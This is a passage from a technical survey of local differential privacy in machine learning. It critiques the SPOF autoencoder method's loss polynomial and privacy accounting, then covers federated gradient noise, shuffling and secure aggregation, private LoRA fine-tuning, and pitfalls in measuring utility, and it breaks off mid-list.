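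Other researchers had already extended the functional mechanism beyond a single data holder. *Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Deep Learning with Unreliable Participants* (2018) draws on it for training among several participants, and *Achieving Differential Privacy in Vertically Partitioned Multiparty Learning* (2019) draws on it for parties that hold different features of the same people.

### How SPOF works

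Habib and colleagues have in mind a network of body sensors that send patients' readings to a hospital in compressed form. Each of m users has an encoder, which turns a record x of n numbers between 0 and 1 into a code h of l numbers, also between 0 and 1. A decoder at the hospital rebuilds the record from the code. For each feature it computes a weighted sum z of the code and passes it through the sigmoid function 1/(1+e^(−z)), which gives a prediction between 0 and 1. The loss for one feature with true value x is the cross-entropy

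x·log(1+e^(−z)) + (1−x)·log(1+e^z).

Habib and colleagues approximate this by a second-order Taylor polynomial around z = 0:

log 2 + (0.5 − x)·z + (0.5x − 0.25)·z².

The constant log 2 does not depend on the data, so only the other two coefficients need noise. When x goes from 0 to 1, they change by 1 and 0.5. Summed over all n features, this gives a sensitivity of 3n/2, which is 21 for the 14 features in the experiment.

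The "stabilisation" in the name refers to a constant that the algorithm adds to the decoder's weights. It biases the output, and Habib and colleagues argue that it makes the loss less sensitive to changes in the noise. To keep the privacy guarantee, they raise the sensitivity to

Δ = 3n/2 + n·c·(c/2 + 2),

where c is the amount by which the constant shifts z.

Each training step takes one record from each user. For every user, the algorithm

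- adds the stabilisation constant to the decoder weights
- adds Laplace noise of scale Δ/(√2·ε) to the two coefficients of each feature
- computes the gradient of the noisy polynomial and updates the encoder and decoder.

The users share a decoder, but its weight matrix has a separate block for each user, and each user's loss depends only on that user's block. As written, the total loss is the sum of the losses of m autoencoders that share no weights. This design therefore doesn't allow averaging over many users, which is the main remedy for local noise.

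### The Fitbit experiment

Habib and colleagues tested SPOF on public Fitbit data, with 14 daily measurements per record, including steps, distance and calories burned. They divided each measurement by its largest value in the data. They used two users, codes of seven numbers and 36,480 training samples, and ran the experiment 100 times for each value of ε. For comparison, they trained the same autoencoder with DP-SGD, which adds noise to the gradients instead of the loss function.

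Averaged over ε, SPOF's reconstruction accuracy was 2.90% higher than DP-SGD's on clean inputs and 3.52% higher on inputs with simulated sensor noise of standard deviation 5. SPOF also took 57.2% less training time. The text doesn't list the values of ε or define reconstruction accuracy, so it is unclear how strict the measure is and whether the gains are percentage points or relative improvements.

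The time saving is plausible, because DP-SGD has to compute and limit the size of each record's gradient and SPOF doesn't. Habib and colleagues count 74% fewer arithmetic operations for SPOF's privacy steps than for DP-SGD's. They assign DP-SGD 34 operations for each gradient entry, mostly for one division. At the expansion point they use, the result of this division is always one half, so a single subtraction is enough, and the saving falls to about 61%.

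Habib and colleagues also tested the functional mechanism on an ordinary autoencoder with one user and no stabilisation constant, and it did worse than both other methods. This comparison can't show how much the constant helps, because the architecture changed too. They chose the constant by trying values from 0 to 2.5 and kept 2.5, the top of the range, where accuracy had levelled off. If those trials used the same records as the final training, they also consumed privacy budget that ε doesn't include.

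SPOF's accuracy barely changed with ε, which Habib and colleagues present as a strength. The hand calculations below, which don't appear in their paper, use its formulas to check whether the privacy noise could leave accuracy unaffected.

### An error in the polynomial

The cross-entropy loss simplifies exactly to log(1+e^z) − x·z, so the data appear only in the term x·z. The correct polynomial is therefore

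log 2 + (0.5 − x)·z + z²/8.

The quadratic coefficient of the Taylor expansion should be 1/8 for every record, but Habib and colleagues have 0.5x − 0.25. They give one second derivative the wrong sign and drop the factor of ½ from the second-order term between two lines of the derivation. Zhang and colleagues' expansion of the logistic loss has the correct 1/8.

The error changes what the model learns. The printed polynomial equals log 2 + (0.5−x)·(z − z²/2). It is smallest at z = 1 for every feature above one half. For features below one half, it has no minimum, so training pushes z away from 1 without limit. The table shows the prediction each loss favours.

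| True value | Exact loss | Correct polynomial | Printed polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.17 | no minimum |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.31 | no minimum |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

Where the loss has no minimum, the prediction moves towards 0 if z starts below 1 and towards 1 if it starts above. The stabilisation constant makes movement towards 1 likely. Adding 2.5 to each of seven weights raises z by 8.75 when the code values are near one half, so the decoder starts by predicting almost exactly 1 for every feature. The Taylor polynomial is also a poor approximation that far from zero. If the experiments used the printed polynomial, the trained model could hardly distinguish low readings from very low ones, or high readings from very high ones.

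In the correct polynomial, only the coefficient 0.5 − x depends on the data, so the sensitivity is 14 instead of 21. Adding noise to 0.5 − x has the same effect as adding noise to x, so a corrected SPOF would give the decoder a noisy version of the record as its training target, with the same noise as the basic method of randomising features.

### How much noise the coefficients get

Habib and colleagues prove their guarantee for the sum of a feature's two coefficients, with a single draw of noise. The algorithm uses the two coefficients separately and gives each its own smaller draw, of scale Δ/(√2·ε). Across all 28 coefficients, one record can change the values by 21 in total. With Δ = 21 the privacy loss is

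21 ÷ (21/(√2·ε)) = √2·ε,

so a stated ε of 1 is really 1.41.

The stabilisation constant has the opposite effect because it makes Δ much larger than 21. With c = 2.5, Δ is about 135, and the 28 coefficients use only about 0.22ε. The extra noise isn't needed because the constant is public and changes the decoder's weights, not the coefficients that receive noise.

The noise on each coefficient has a standard deviation of Δ/ε. At ε = 1 this is 135, while the coefficients are never larger than 0.5. At ε = 10 the noise is still 27 times the size of the largest coefficient, and the two are equal only at an ε of about 270.

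The noise is even larger if c means what it does elsewhere in the paper, which is the shift in z caused by adding 2.5 to each weight. That shift is 2.5 times the sum of the seven code values.

| Reading of the constant | c | Sensitivity, and standard deviation of the noise at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No constant | 0 | 21 |
| c is the number added to each weight | 2.5 | 135 |
| c is the shift in z, code values of one half | 8.75 | 802 |
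| c is the shift in z, code values near 1 | 17.5 | 2,655 |

If c is the shift in z, the size of the noise depends on the user's own code. The Laplace mechanism doesn't allow this, since that size could reveal something about the data.

By the same formulas, DP-SGD should need much less noise than SPOF. On clean inputs each entry of the gradient is 0.5 − x, so the gradient's length is at most 1.87, which is below the clipping threshold of 4, and the sensitivity is 14. At ε = 1, DP-SGD's noise then has a standard deviation of 20, compared with 135 for SPOF. Habib and colleagues also give a sensitivity of 112 for gradients that reach the threshold. If they used 112 throughout, DP-SGD received eight times as much noise as clean inputs require, and the comparison favoured SPOF. If they used 14, SPOF was more accurate despite having seven times as much noise, which suggests that something other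 than the noise determined the accuracy.

SPOF does not avoid noisy gradients either, although Habib and colleagues say it does. The slope of the noisy polynomial is the sum of the original slope, the noise on the linear coefficient, and 2z times the noise on the quadratic coefficient. The algorithm draws new noise at every training step, so each step uses a newly perturbed gradient. The original functional mechanism avoids this by adding noise once, before training starts.

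### What the noise doesn't cover

In Zhang and colleagues' method, the polynomial is a function of the model's weights, and its coefficients contain all the information about the data that training uses. SPOF's polynomial is a function of z, which the decoder computes from the code h. Because h comes from the user's raw record, the data also enter training through h, and the algorithm adds no noise to h.

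Habib and colleagues describe an adversary at the hospital who sees only the noisy mechanism's output, but in their application the hospital also receives this code, h, and decodes it to monitor the patient's health. Two records with different codes always produce different messages, so no finite ε can satisfy LDP for a message that includes h. Anyone who has the encoder's weights can also invert the sigmoid and obtain seven exact equations about the patient's 14 readings.

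Keeping the code h secret wouldn't solve the problem if the adversary could see the decoder change. For each feature, the update to a user's seven decoder weights is a single noisy number multiplied by h. If the first two code values are 0.2 and 0.6, the first two weights change in the ratio 1 to 3, however large the noise is. An observer who compares the weights before and after a step can therefore compute h up to a constant factor. The encoder update for each code value is proportional to the raw record x, so the encoder updates leak in the same way and would have to stay on the device.

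The stated ε can therefore cover only the noisy coefficients. To protect the whole message, the device could also add noise to the code. The code's seven numbers, each between 0 and 1, have a sensitivity of 7, so with a budget of ε = 1 for the code alone, the noise on each number would have a standard deviation of 9.9.

The functional mechanism would also work if the encoder were linear. The loss polynomial would then depend on the data only through the 14 readings and the 105 products of pairs of readings (squares included). A device could send these 119 numbers once with noise of scale 119/ε, and the hospital could train on them for as long as it liked. Averaged over all 36,480 records in Habib and colleagues' data, each number would have an error of about 0.88 at ε = 1 and about 0.09 at ε = 10, while the true averages lie between 0 and 1. This version would protect everything that leaves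 the device for one record and allow pooling across users, but its accuracy would still be poor at small ε.

### How many records one epsilon covers

Habib and colleagues write that SPOF protects each user rather than each sample. Their definition compares two datasets that differ in one user's data, but each dataset is a mini-batch with one record per user. The proof therefore covers one record in one training step.

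If the 36,480 samples cover both users, each user supplies 18,240. Each of a user's samples produces new noisy coefficients about that user, so privacy loss accumulates across one user's records, though not across users. In the worst case, a user's total budget after one pass is 18,240 times the stated ε, and each further pass adds the same amount. Keeping that total at 1 for a single pass would require noise with a standard deviation of about 2.5 million on each coefficient.

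Even with the weaker guarantee, the noise is hard to average out. At ε = 1 per record, the mean of one coefficient over a user's 18,240 records has an error of about 1, twice the size of the largest coefficient.

Protecting everything a user contributes doesn't always reduce utility this much. *Learning with User-Level Local Differential Privacy* (2024) shows that for bounded data, the best methods learn almost as fast under a user-level guarantee as under an item-level one. Those methods are designed for user-level protection, whereas SPOF draws new noise for every record.

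### Sensor noise as a source of privacy

Body sensors are noisy, and Habib and colleagues argue that this noise can replace some of the noise that must be added for privacy. They rewrite the decoder's input under sensor noise as b·z − t, where b and t depend on the noise, and conclude that the sensitivity is b times its usual value. In their simulations, b is below 1 with probability at least one half when the sensor noise is large enough. SPOF would then need less added noise at least half of the time.

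But b measures a change of variable, and a suitable t can produce any b. Sensor noise doesn't change the polynomial's coefficients when they are written in terms of the decoder's actual input. The paper defines b as the sum of seven factors that each equal 1 when the sensors are perfect, so without sensor noise b is 7 and the formula would give seven times the usual privacy noise. To set the noise, the device would also need to know b, and therefore the sensor's exact error on each reading, which it could instead use to correct the reading.

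Sensor noise can protect privacy if the collector sees only the noisy readings. Independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5 on 14 readings between 0 and 1 would by itself give about ε = 3.2 with δ = 10⁻⁵ for one record. SPOF doesn't gain this protection because its loss compares the output with the clean reading, which a real sensor wouldn't provide. A guarantee that depends on a faulty sensor would also weaken if the sensor were repaired.

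The sensor-noise experiment also suggests that the accuracy measure may not detect poor reconstruction. If the noise of 5 applies to the rescaled readings, as in the paper's formulas, it is five times their entire range. At that level, even if all 14 readings rose and fell together and were spread evenly between 0 and 1, which would favour reconstruction, the best linear reconstruction from the noisy inputs would explain less than 5% of the variation between records. Habib and colleagues nevertheless report that accuracy stays high, as it would for a model that always predicted the average reading.

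### Why a flat accuracy curve is a warning sign

At ε = 0 a report is pure noise, so the accuracy of any LDP method must eventually fall as ε shrinks. In theory, the effective sample size for 36,480 records with 14 features is of the order of 26,000 at ε = 10, 2,600 at ε = 1 and 26 at ε = 0.1. If accuracy stays level over that range, this suggests that it isn't coming from the randomised reports, rather than that the method is unusually robust.

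A flat stretch in the accuracy curve may not indicate a problem if it is close to the accuracy without noise and the curve drops at smaller ε, as in LDP-Slicing's face recognition results. In Qin and Bai's results, the flat stretch was instead at the level reached by always guessing the same answer.

The calculations suggest three explanations for SPOF's accuracy. It may come from the raw codes, which carry the same information at every ε. It may come from predicting typical values, which is easier for the wearable data if most readings cluster near their averages. Or the stabilisation constant may push the sigmoid so far into its flat region that noise in the weights hardly affects the output. Habib and colleagues give an explanation close to the third, that the stabilised loss is robust to the scale of the noise, but they don't test whether the output still depends on the user's record.

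Training SPOF with every coefficient replaced by noise alone, as at ε = 0, and everything else unchanged would show whether the protected coefficients matter. If accuracy stayed the same, the coefficients contributed nothing, and the model either relied on the raw codes or predicted typical values. Giving the decoder the code of a different, randomly chosen record would show which, because accuracy would collapse in the first case and barely change in the second.

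## Adding noise to each user's gradients or model updates

In federated learning, a server sends the current model to many devices. Each device trains it on its own data and sends back only the change in the parameters, called an update, and the server averages the updates into a new model. The raw data never leave the device, but an update can still reveal them. In *Protection Against Reconstruction and Its Applications in Private Federated Learning*, Bhowmick, Duchi and colleagues (2018) point out that in linear or logistic regression, the gradient on one record is the record multiplied by a single number, so anyone who sees the gradient learns the record up to scale. Under LDP, each device therefore randomises its update before sending it.

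### From gradient to report

One round of training has five steps:

1. The device computes the gradient g of the loss on its data, or trains for several steps and takes the total change in the parameters.
2. It clips the result. If g is longer than a limit C, the device shrinks it to length C.
3. It adds noise, or samples a random direction that leans towards g.
4. It sends this randomised version to the server.
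5. The server averages the reports and moves the model.

Two gradients clipped to norm C can be up to 2C apart, since they can point in opposite directions. The usual formula for Gaussian noise then sets the standard deviation on each of the d parameters to 2C·√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, which is 9.7C at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The formula holds only for ε up to 1.

DP-SGD, which Habib and colleagues compared with SPOF, uses the same clipping, but a trusted trainer sums a batch of clipped gradients and adds noise once to the sum. In the local form, every device adds that much noise to its own gradient. After the server averages n reports, the noise typically has length 9.7·C·√(d/n)/ε, compared with 9.7·C·√d/(nε) for the trusted trainer. With 10,000 devices, 1,000 parameters and ε = 1, the local noise is three times as long as the longest possible clipped gradient, and the central noise is 3% of that gradient's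 length.

With Gaussian noise, one step needs about 94·d/ε² local reports to keep the noise's Euclidean length at or below C. Laplace noise is worse for large models because its scale depends on the sum of absolute changes, which can be √d times the Euclidean length. It needs 8d²/ε² reports, fewer than Gaussian noise only when d is below about 12.

### Sending a random direction

PrivUnit, by Bhowmick and colleagues, refines the half-sphere mechanism of Duchi and colleagues by narrowing the half-sphere to a smaller cap around the true direction. For a unit vector u, the device draws a random unit vector V from the cap where V·u is at least γ with probability p, and from the rest of the sphere otherwise. It then stretches V so that the average report equals u. A point inside the cap is more likely than a point outside by the factor

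[p/(1−p)] · [area outside the cap / area of the cap],

which must not exceed e^ε. A larger ε therefore allows a narrower cap, with γ of order √(ε/d).

The table gives the number of reports needed to keep the noise in one average no longer than C at ε = 1. The last column uses a half-sphere (γ = 0) and assumes that every update has length exactly C.

| Parameters d | Laplace noise | Gaussian noise, δ = 10⁻⁵ | Random direction |
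|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 800 | 940 | 70 |
| 1,000 | 8 million | 94,000 | 7,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 8 trillion | 94 million | 7.4 million |

With a half-sphere, the error hardly improves once ε is much above 1, because in high dimensions a random point in the half-sphere is almost perpendicular to the true direction, even if the device always picks the correct half. Narrowing the cap lets the squared error keep falling like d/ε, which matches the lower bound Duchi and Rogers proved.

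Updates also differ in length, so the device reports the length separately with its own privacy budget. It rounds the length to one of a fixed set of levels, applies randomised response and corrects for the bias this introduces. With 30 levels and a budget of 10, it sends the right level 99.9% of the time.

Bhowmick and colleagues simulated logistic regression with 500 parameters and 100,000 users. The model did no better than random guessing until ε reached about 62, one-eighth of the number of parameters. They also trained image classifiers with between one and three million parameters, using privacy budgets of 50 to 5,000 for the direction of each update. Accuracy was close to that of non-private training at the largest budgets but substantially lower at smaller ones. The budgets are so large because, in their MNIST settings, even at ε = 500 a user's noisy update points about 89 degrees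 away from the true update and is 58 times as long. Averaging the 200 noisy updates in each round still leaves noise about four times as long as a true update, so the model has to learn over many rounds.

Bhowmick and colleagues defend these budgets by considering a weaker adversary, such as a curious employee who knows little about a user in advance and wants to rebuild the user's data. If the target consists of k numbers, the probability of a guess that has correlation a with it is at most

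e^(ε + ρ₀ − ka²/2)

for a up to 0.71, where ρ₀ measures what the adversary knows beforehand. For a photo of 3,072 numbers, a = 0.5 and ρ₀ = 0, the exponent is ε − 384, so even ε = 100 makes a good reconstruction extremely unlikely. For a thumbnail of 64 numbers, it is ε − 8, and a budget above 8 guarantees nothing. Real photos are also far more predictable than ρ₀ = 0 assumes, and the bound offers no protection for a yes/no fact, such as whether the photo shows a particular person. *sqSGD* (2022) adopts the same reasoning and chooses ε to be just small enough to prevent reconstruction.

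*Local Differential Privacy for Federated Learning* (Chamikara, Liu and colleagues, 2022) avoids adding noise to the parameters because there are too many of them to share one budget. Instead, each client randomises the features that enter the network and trains on the result. The paper reports accuracy of up to 98% at ε = 0.5, but the probabilities used in the randomisation don't guarantee that ε. The method writes each record as a long string of bits and, in half of the string, sends each bit truthfully with probability of about α/(1+α), where α is a setting independent of ε. At α = 10 this probability is 91%, which uses a budget of 2.3 per bit, so half of a 10,000-bit string uses about 11,500. The proof offsets this loss against a loss of the opposite sign in the other half, but the two can't cancel because a collector can ignore the other half.

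### One report per user

Privacy budgets add up over training rounds. In the earlier example of 100 rounds at ε = 0.1, finer accounting with δ = 10⁻⁵ lowers the total from 10 to about 5.9. If the total must stay at 1, the designer can divide either the budget or the users among the rounds.

Suppose a million users train a model for 100 rounds, each with a total privacy budget of ε = 1. If every user reports in every round and the privacy losses are simply added up, each report is limited to ε = 0.01 and has 10,000 times the noise variance of a report at ε = 1. If a different 10,000 users report in each round at ε = 1, the server has a hundredth as many reports to average, but the noise in the average is still ten times smaller. With Gaussian noise and tighter privacy accounting, the two designs have about the same noise, but dividing the users is simpler and doesn't require anyone to stay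 online.

*Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Online Local Private Learning with SGD* takes this to its limit, with one user per step and one report per user. User i receives the current parameters θ_{i−1}, and the server updates them to

θ_i = θ_{i−1} − η_i · (gradient on user i's data + noise),

where the step size η_i = η·i^(−α) shrinks over time. Users may choose different budgets. The averaged version runs the same steps and then returns the mean of all the θ_i.

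For a strongly convex loss, one that curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount m, the final parameters satisfy

E‖θ_n − θ*‖² ≤ C₀²(1+Ω)·η/(m·n^α) + smaller terms.

Here θ* is the best parameter vector and C₀ bounds the length of any gradient. Ω is the expected squared length of the noise when C₀ = 1. For Gaussian noise, this is the 94·d/ε² given earlier. The error of the averaged version falls as 1/n when α is between ½ and 1, and its main privacy term is C₀²(1+Ω)/(mn). One pass over n users therefore reduces accuracy about as much as averaging a single private gradient from each user. Without strong convexity, the excess loss of the averaged version falls as 1/√n at best.

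For Laplace noise, the paper gives Ω a growth rate of d³ (ln d)². But the noise it describes has an expected squared length of exactly 8d²/ε², so Ω only needs to grow as d², which is still worse than the Gaussian rate of d.

The simulations used linear regression with 300,000 users and 200 repetitions. The Gaussian guarantee, μ, means that distinguishing between a user's two possible inputs is at least as hard as distinguishing between draws from normal distributions centred on 0 and on μ. A μ of 1 corresponds to ε = 3 with δ = 0.0015, or to about ε = 4.4 with δ = 10⁻⁵. Gaussian noise at μ = 1 and Laplace noise at ε = 3 gave about the same error with five features, but Gaussian noise gave clearly lower error with ten. This matches the noise formulas, which give squared noise lengths of 20 for Gaussian and 22 for Laplace with five parameters, and 40 and 89 with ten.

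A test used 800,000 synthetic insurance records with about ten features each to predict medical charges. For μ of 1 or more, the error was close to that of non-private training. Averaging the parameters mostly hurt there, because the average included the poor early values. Local noise on gradients works well when, as here, there are few parameters and very many users.

Clipping can also introduce a bias that adding more users won't remove. In a logistic regression with three features, clipping made all the parameter estimates too high. The paper recommends giving outlying records less weight in the loss, which bounds the gradient without introducing that bias.

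### Noise for each record or for each client

Papers on federated learning often use "local differential privacy" for a weaker guarantee than the one defined at the start. In the experiments in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2020), each client runs DP-SGD on its own dataset and sends the resulting model to the server. Clients don't need to trust the server, but the unit of privacy is one record, not everything the client holds. Each client is in effect the trusted curator of its own records, so it can hide one record among the others with little noise.

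In their central version, the server clips each client's whole update and adds noise to the average. Clients have to trust the server, but ε covers everything a client contributes. The table gives test accuracy, with δ = 10⁻⁵ or a similar value for every ε. In all rows but the last, one client in each round attacked the model, which lowers accuracy by a few points even without noise.

| Task | Participants | No noise | Noise by clients, ε per record | Noise by server, ε per participant |
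|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (EMNIST) | 2,400 | 92% | 62–69% at ε = 3, 82% at 7.5 | 78% at ε = 3, 83% at 8 |
| Photos (CIFAR-10) | 100 | 84% | 67% at ε = 2.5, 79% at 7 | 78% at ε = 2.8, 82% at 6 |
| Next word (Reddit) | 51,548 | about 20% | 15% at ε = 1.7 | 16% at ε = 1.2 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 660,120 | about 80% | 58% at ε = 1.9 | 55% at ε = 2.2 |
| Photos (CIFAR-100) | 4 | 82% | 68% at ε = 8.6 | 69% at ε = 5.8 |

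On digits and CIFAR-10, adding noise at the server gave better accuracy at a similar ε, even though it protected a whole client rather than a single record. Naseri and colleagues warn that equal values of ε don't mean equal privacy for the two methods. For a client with 100 images, a guarantee of ε = 3 per image converts to ε = 300 for the whole client. The standard conversion also multiplies δ by so much that it exceeds 1, which leaves no guarantee.

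The accuracy in the last row is hard to reconcile with the ε stated for the server. With four participants, each supplies a quarter of the average. Hiding one participant's update at ε = 5.8, even for a single round, requires adding noise to every parameter with a standard deviation of about a fifth of the clipping limit. For a network with a million parameters, this noise would be about 200 times as long as the averaged update, and a model trained with it would be unlikely to reach 69% accuracy on 100 classes.

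### An ε of 100 in every round

Varsani's (2025) bachelor's thesis, *Evaluation of Differential Privacy Mechanisms on Federated Learning*, compared three noise mechanisms on CIFAR-10. One hundred clients held the data, and 10 or 20 of them took part in each of 200 rounds. Each participating client added noise to its whole update, with a starting ε of 100 to 200 per round. An adaptive rule lowered ε slightly when the model stopped improving. With 10 clients per round and ε = 150, Laplace noise gave 62% accuracy and Gaussian noise 45%, compared with about 78% without noise. Gaussian noise with an adaptive clipping limit did worst.

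The ranking is the opposite of what theory predicts for a large network. Varsani set both the largest change in the sum of absolute values, which determines Laplace noise, and the largest change in Euclidean length, which determines Gaussian noise, to 1. In a network with a million parameters, the first can be a thousand times the second. The Laplace version ranked higher because, with both set to 1, its noise had a standard deviation of 1.4/ε, compared with 2.2/ε for the Gaussian version. The adaptive version started from a limit of 5 and so added about five times as much noise as the fixed Gaussian one.

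Neither of the fixed-limit versions clips the updates. Varsani assumes they are already within the limit, so even the guarantee for one round depends on an unenforced assumption. Lowering the assumed limit from 1 to 0.5 raised accuracy to 72% for Laplace noise and 60% for Gaussian noise. This change halved the noise without making the updates any smaller.

Even if the updates stayed within the limit, the privacy guarantee would be very weak, because the factor e^ε is about 10^43 at ε = 100. The Gaussian guarantee is weaker still because the usual formula doesn't hold for such a large ε. With the thesis's δ of 0.01, the exact conversion turns a stated ε of 100 into about 1,100, and a stated 200 into about 4,400. A δ of 0.01 is also very loose for 100 clients, since a system could publish one random client's update in full and still satisfy it.

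Each client takes part in 20 to 40 of the 200 rounds on average. Summed over those rounds, a stated ε of 100 to 200 per round comes to between 2,000 and 8,000 per client, before the adaptive rule's small savings. The rule computes each client's ε from its own trained model, so the amount of noise depends on the private data, which violates an assumption of the Laplace and Gaussian mechanisms. At these settings the noise may still disrupt particular attacks, but the mathematical guarantee provides no meaningful protection.

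### Hiding each update among the others

A local report needs a lot of noise because the server knows who sent it. With shuffling, an intermediary removes the senders' identities and mixes the reports before passing them on. If 10,000 users answer a yes/no question by randomised response at ε = 1, the server learns only the number of yes reports. The randomisation gives that count a standard deviation of 44, while changing one user's true answer shifts its expected value by 0.46. Each user then has a guarantee of about ε = 0.03 with δ = 10⁻⁵ against anyone who sees only the shuffled reports.

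Because shuffling adds privacy, a designer can let devices add less noise and still keep a strong guarantee for the shuffled batch. Users then have to trust the intermediary to mix the reports and not share its records with the server. If it shares them, users have only the weaker local guarantee.

Secure aggregation gives the server only the sum of the updates. In one common design, each pair of devices agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Every masked update looks random, and the masks cancel in the sum. Each of the n devices can then add noise with only 1/n of the variance that a trusted trainer would use. In the earlier example with 10,000 devices and 1,000 parameters, this shortens the noise by a factor of 100, from three times the longest possible gradient to 3% of it.

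With secure aggregation, users must trust the cryptography and the honesty of most other devices. If the server controls many of the devices, it can subtract their noise from the sum, and if devices drop out, their share of the noise is missing. Masking alone isn't enough because, as Naseri and colleagues note, the combined parameters can still leak information about the training data. Bhowmick and colleagues also object that each device's work grows with the number of participants and that the protocol needs several exchanges of messages, which is difficult for phones.

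### Fine-tuning language models

Language models have billions of parameters, so adding local noise to all of them is impractical. Most recent work uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to a weight matrix. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix and a rank of 8, this cuts the number of trained values from 16.8 million to 65,536. By the earlier formula, an average at ε = 1 would then need about 6 million Gaussian reports instead of 1.6 billion to keep the noise vector no longer than the clipping limit. Most federated projects still have far fewer clients than that for a single round.

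LoRA also creates a new difficulty, because the two noisy matrices are multiplied together. If N_A and N_B are the noise in A and B, the product is

BA + B·N_A + N_B·A + N_B·N_A.

The last term contains no signal and grows with the square of the noise level. Freezing A and training only B removes the terms with N_A but limits what the model can learn. *Differentially Private Federated Low Rank Adaptation Beyond Fixed-Matrix* (2025) proposes FedASK, which uses DP-SGD on the clients while still letting both matrices learn. FedASK improved on earlier private methods by up to 11.5% on MMLU (general knowledge) with a 7-billion-parameter model, and by up to 46% on GSM8K (school maths problems) with a 13-billion-parameter model. These comparisons don't show how much accuracy is lost compared with non-private training. According to *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large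 Models* (2026), private federated LoRA still performs noticeably worse than non-private federated LoRA.

The unit of privacy varies here too. In *DP-FedLoRA* (2025), each client clips its trained LoRA matrices and adds Gaussian noise before sending them, so the noise applies to the client's whole contribution in that round. *FedMentor* (2025) does much the same for mental health applications, sets a different ε for each domain, and describes the guarantee as user-level. The earlier DP-LoRA clips the gradient of each training example, which protects one example at a time. In *FedShield-LLM* (2025), clients discard the least important values in their LoRA updates and encrypt the rest, and the server adds up the encrypted updates without decrypting any one client's.

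In *Beyond Parameter Aggregation* (2026), each client fine-tunes its own model with a differentially private method, uses it to answer a shared list of public prompts, and sends only the answers instead of model parameters. Because the answers are post-processing of a private model, they have the same privacy guarantee as the model, which covers one record in the client's dataset. Adding prompts doesn't increase ε, but each new round of private training on the same records does.

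## How model quality is measured and compared across methods

Two methods are comparable only if their ε values refer to the same privacy protection and their quality figures measure the same kind of usefulness. The results so far use several measures, including clean accuracy, forecasting error in kilowatt-hours and training time, and each is incomplete.

### What each measure leaves out

Mansbridge and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that clean accuracy, measured on unaltered data, can be far higher than private accuracy, measured on noisy inputs. Private accuracy depends on two budgets, one for the training reports and one for the test reports, so a paper that gives a single ε is ambiguous. If a user sends the same record once for training and again, with new noise, for a prediction, the two budgets add.

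Accuracy is an average, so it can hide a group that the model serves badly. Near and Darais (2023) give an example with census data in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US standards agency NIST. Private classifiers predicted people's type of housing much more accurately for the majority race than for all other races combined, at every ε plotted. Noise of a given size distorts a small group's statistics more than a large group's.

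Excess risk compares a model with the best possible one of its kind, so a model with no excess risk can still be poor if every model of that kind is poor at the task. On real data nobody knows the best possible model, so researchers usually compare with the same model trained without noise. That baseline may already include some losses. In Qin and Bai's simulations, the noise-free error of about 11% is for curves that the device had already reduced to four numbers, so comparing with it leaves out any accuracy lost in that reduction.

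For rebuilt data, the usual measure is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the original values and the rebuilt ones. Image researchers often convert it to a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(R² / MSE),

where R is the range of the data. For values between 0 and 1, an MSE of 0.01 gives 20 dB. But suppose a wearable's readings cluster around their average with a standard deviation of 0.1. A model that always outputs the average also gets an MSE of 0.01 and 20 dB, although it has learned nothing about any one user. Dividing the MSE by the variance of the data exposes this, because the result is 1 for such a model and 0 for perfect reconstruction.

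Averaging PSNRs across images can also make a method look better than it is. If half of the images have an MSE of 0.001 and half have 0.1, their PSNRs are 30 and 10 dB, which average 20 dB, but the PSNR of the average MSE is only 13 dB. Researchers also use PSNR to score attackers' reconstructions, where a high value is bad for privacy.

Papers count different parts of the process as training time. Habib and colleagues report 57.2% less training time than DP-SGD, while Cao and colleagues report that randomisation on the device takes 5.5 milliseconds per photo. Neither figure includes the hours a server may spend waiting for phones between rounds. A method that finishes sooner but at a lower accuracy hasn't necessarily saved time, so it is fairer to compare how long each method takes to reach the same accuracy.

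### One result, eight descriptions

Suppose a hospital group trains a classifier under local differential privacy to predict a complication that 20% of patients have. The group tests the model on 10,000 unaltered records. The model finds 400 of the 2,000 patients with the complication and raises 200 false alarms among the other 8,000, so it is right 82% of the time. The same model trained without noise is right 86% of the time, and a model trained only on a public dataset is right 81% of the time.

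| Way of reporting the result | Figure |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 82% |
| Compared with a coin toss | 32 points better |
| Compared with always predicting "no complication" | 2 points better |
| Compared with the model trained on public data alone | 1 point better |
| Compared with the noise-free model | 4 points worse |
| Number of errors compared with the noise-free model | 29% more |
| Average of the accuracies for the two groups of patients | 59% (a constant guess gets 50%) |
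| Share of complications found | 20% |

All eight figures are correct. A paper that reports only the first two makes the model sound useful, although the model misses four out of five complications.

Papers often leave out the public-data baseline, which matters most for methods that rely on auxiliary data. A collector that already holds thousands of unprotected photos could label a few hundred by hand and train a model on those. The contribution of the users' reports is only the improvement over that model.

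Near and Darais suggest another comparison, with the same statistic computed without noise from a random fraction of the data. This gives an effective sample size, like the one for the yes/no survey. For a classifier, a researcher can train the noise-free model on smaller and smaller samples until its accuracy drops to that of the private model.

### Predicting private accuracy without an experiment

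Measuring a classifier's accuracy under local differential privacy normally requires a new experiment for each ε. *Quantifying Classifier Utility under Local Differential Privacy* (Zheng and Hu, 2026) instead calculates a lower bound on that accuracy, using how far the noise tends to move a value and how far the value can move before the classifier's prediction changes.

Their introductory example has one feature between 0 and 1. The classifier outputs "class 1" for values from 0.2 to 0.8, and the user's value is 0.5, so an error of up to 0.3 doesn't change the output. Laplace noise of scale 1/ε stays within 0.3 with probability 1 − e^(−0.3ε), which is 45% at ε = 2 and reaches 80% at an ε of about 5.4. A version of the piecewise mechanism that keeps its reports between 0 and 1 has an error of at most 0.3 in 85% of cases at ε = 2.

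As a baseline, a random number between 0 and 1, which carries no information about the user, would fall between 0.2 and 0.8 in 60% of cases. Laplace noise at ε = 2 therefore does worse for this user than ignoring the data.

For a classifier with several features, the method has four steps:

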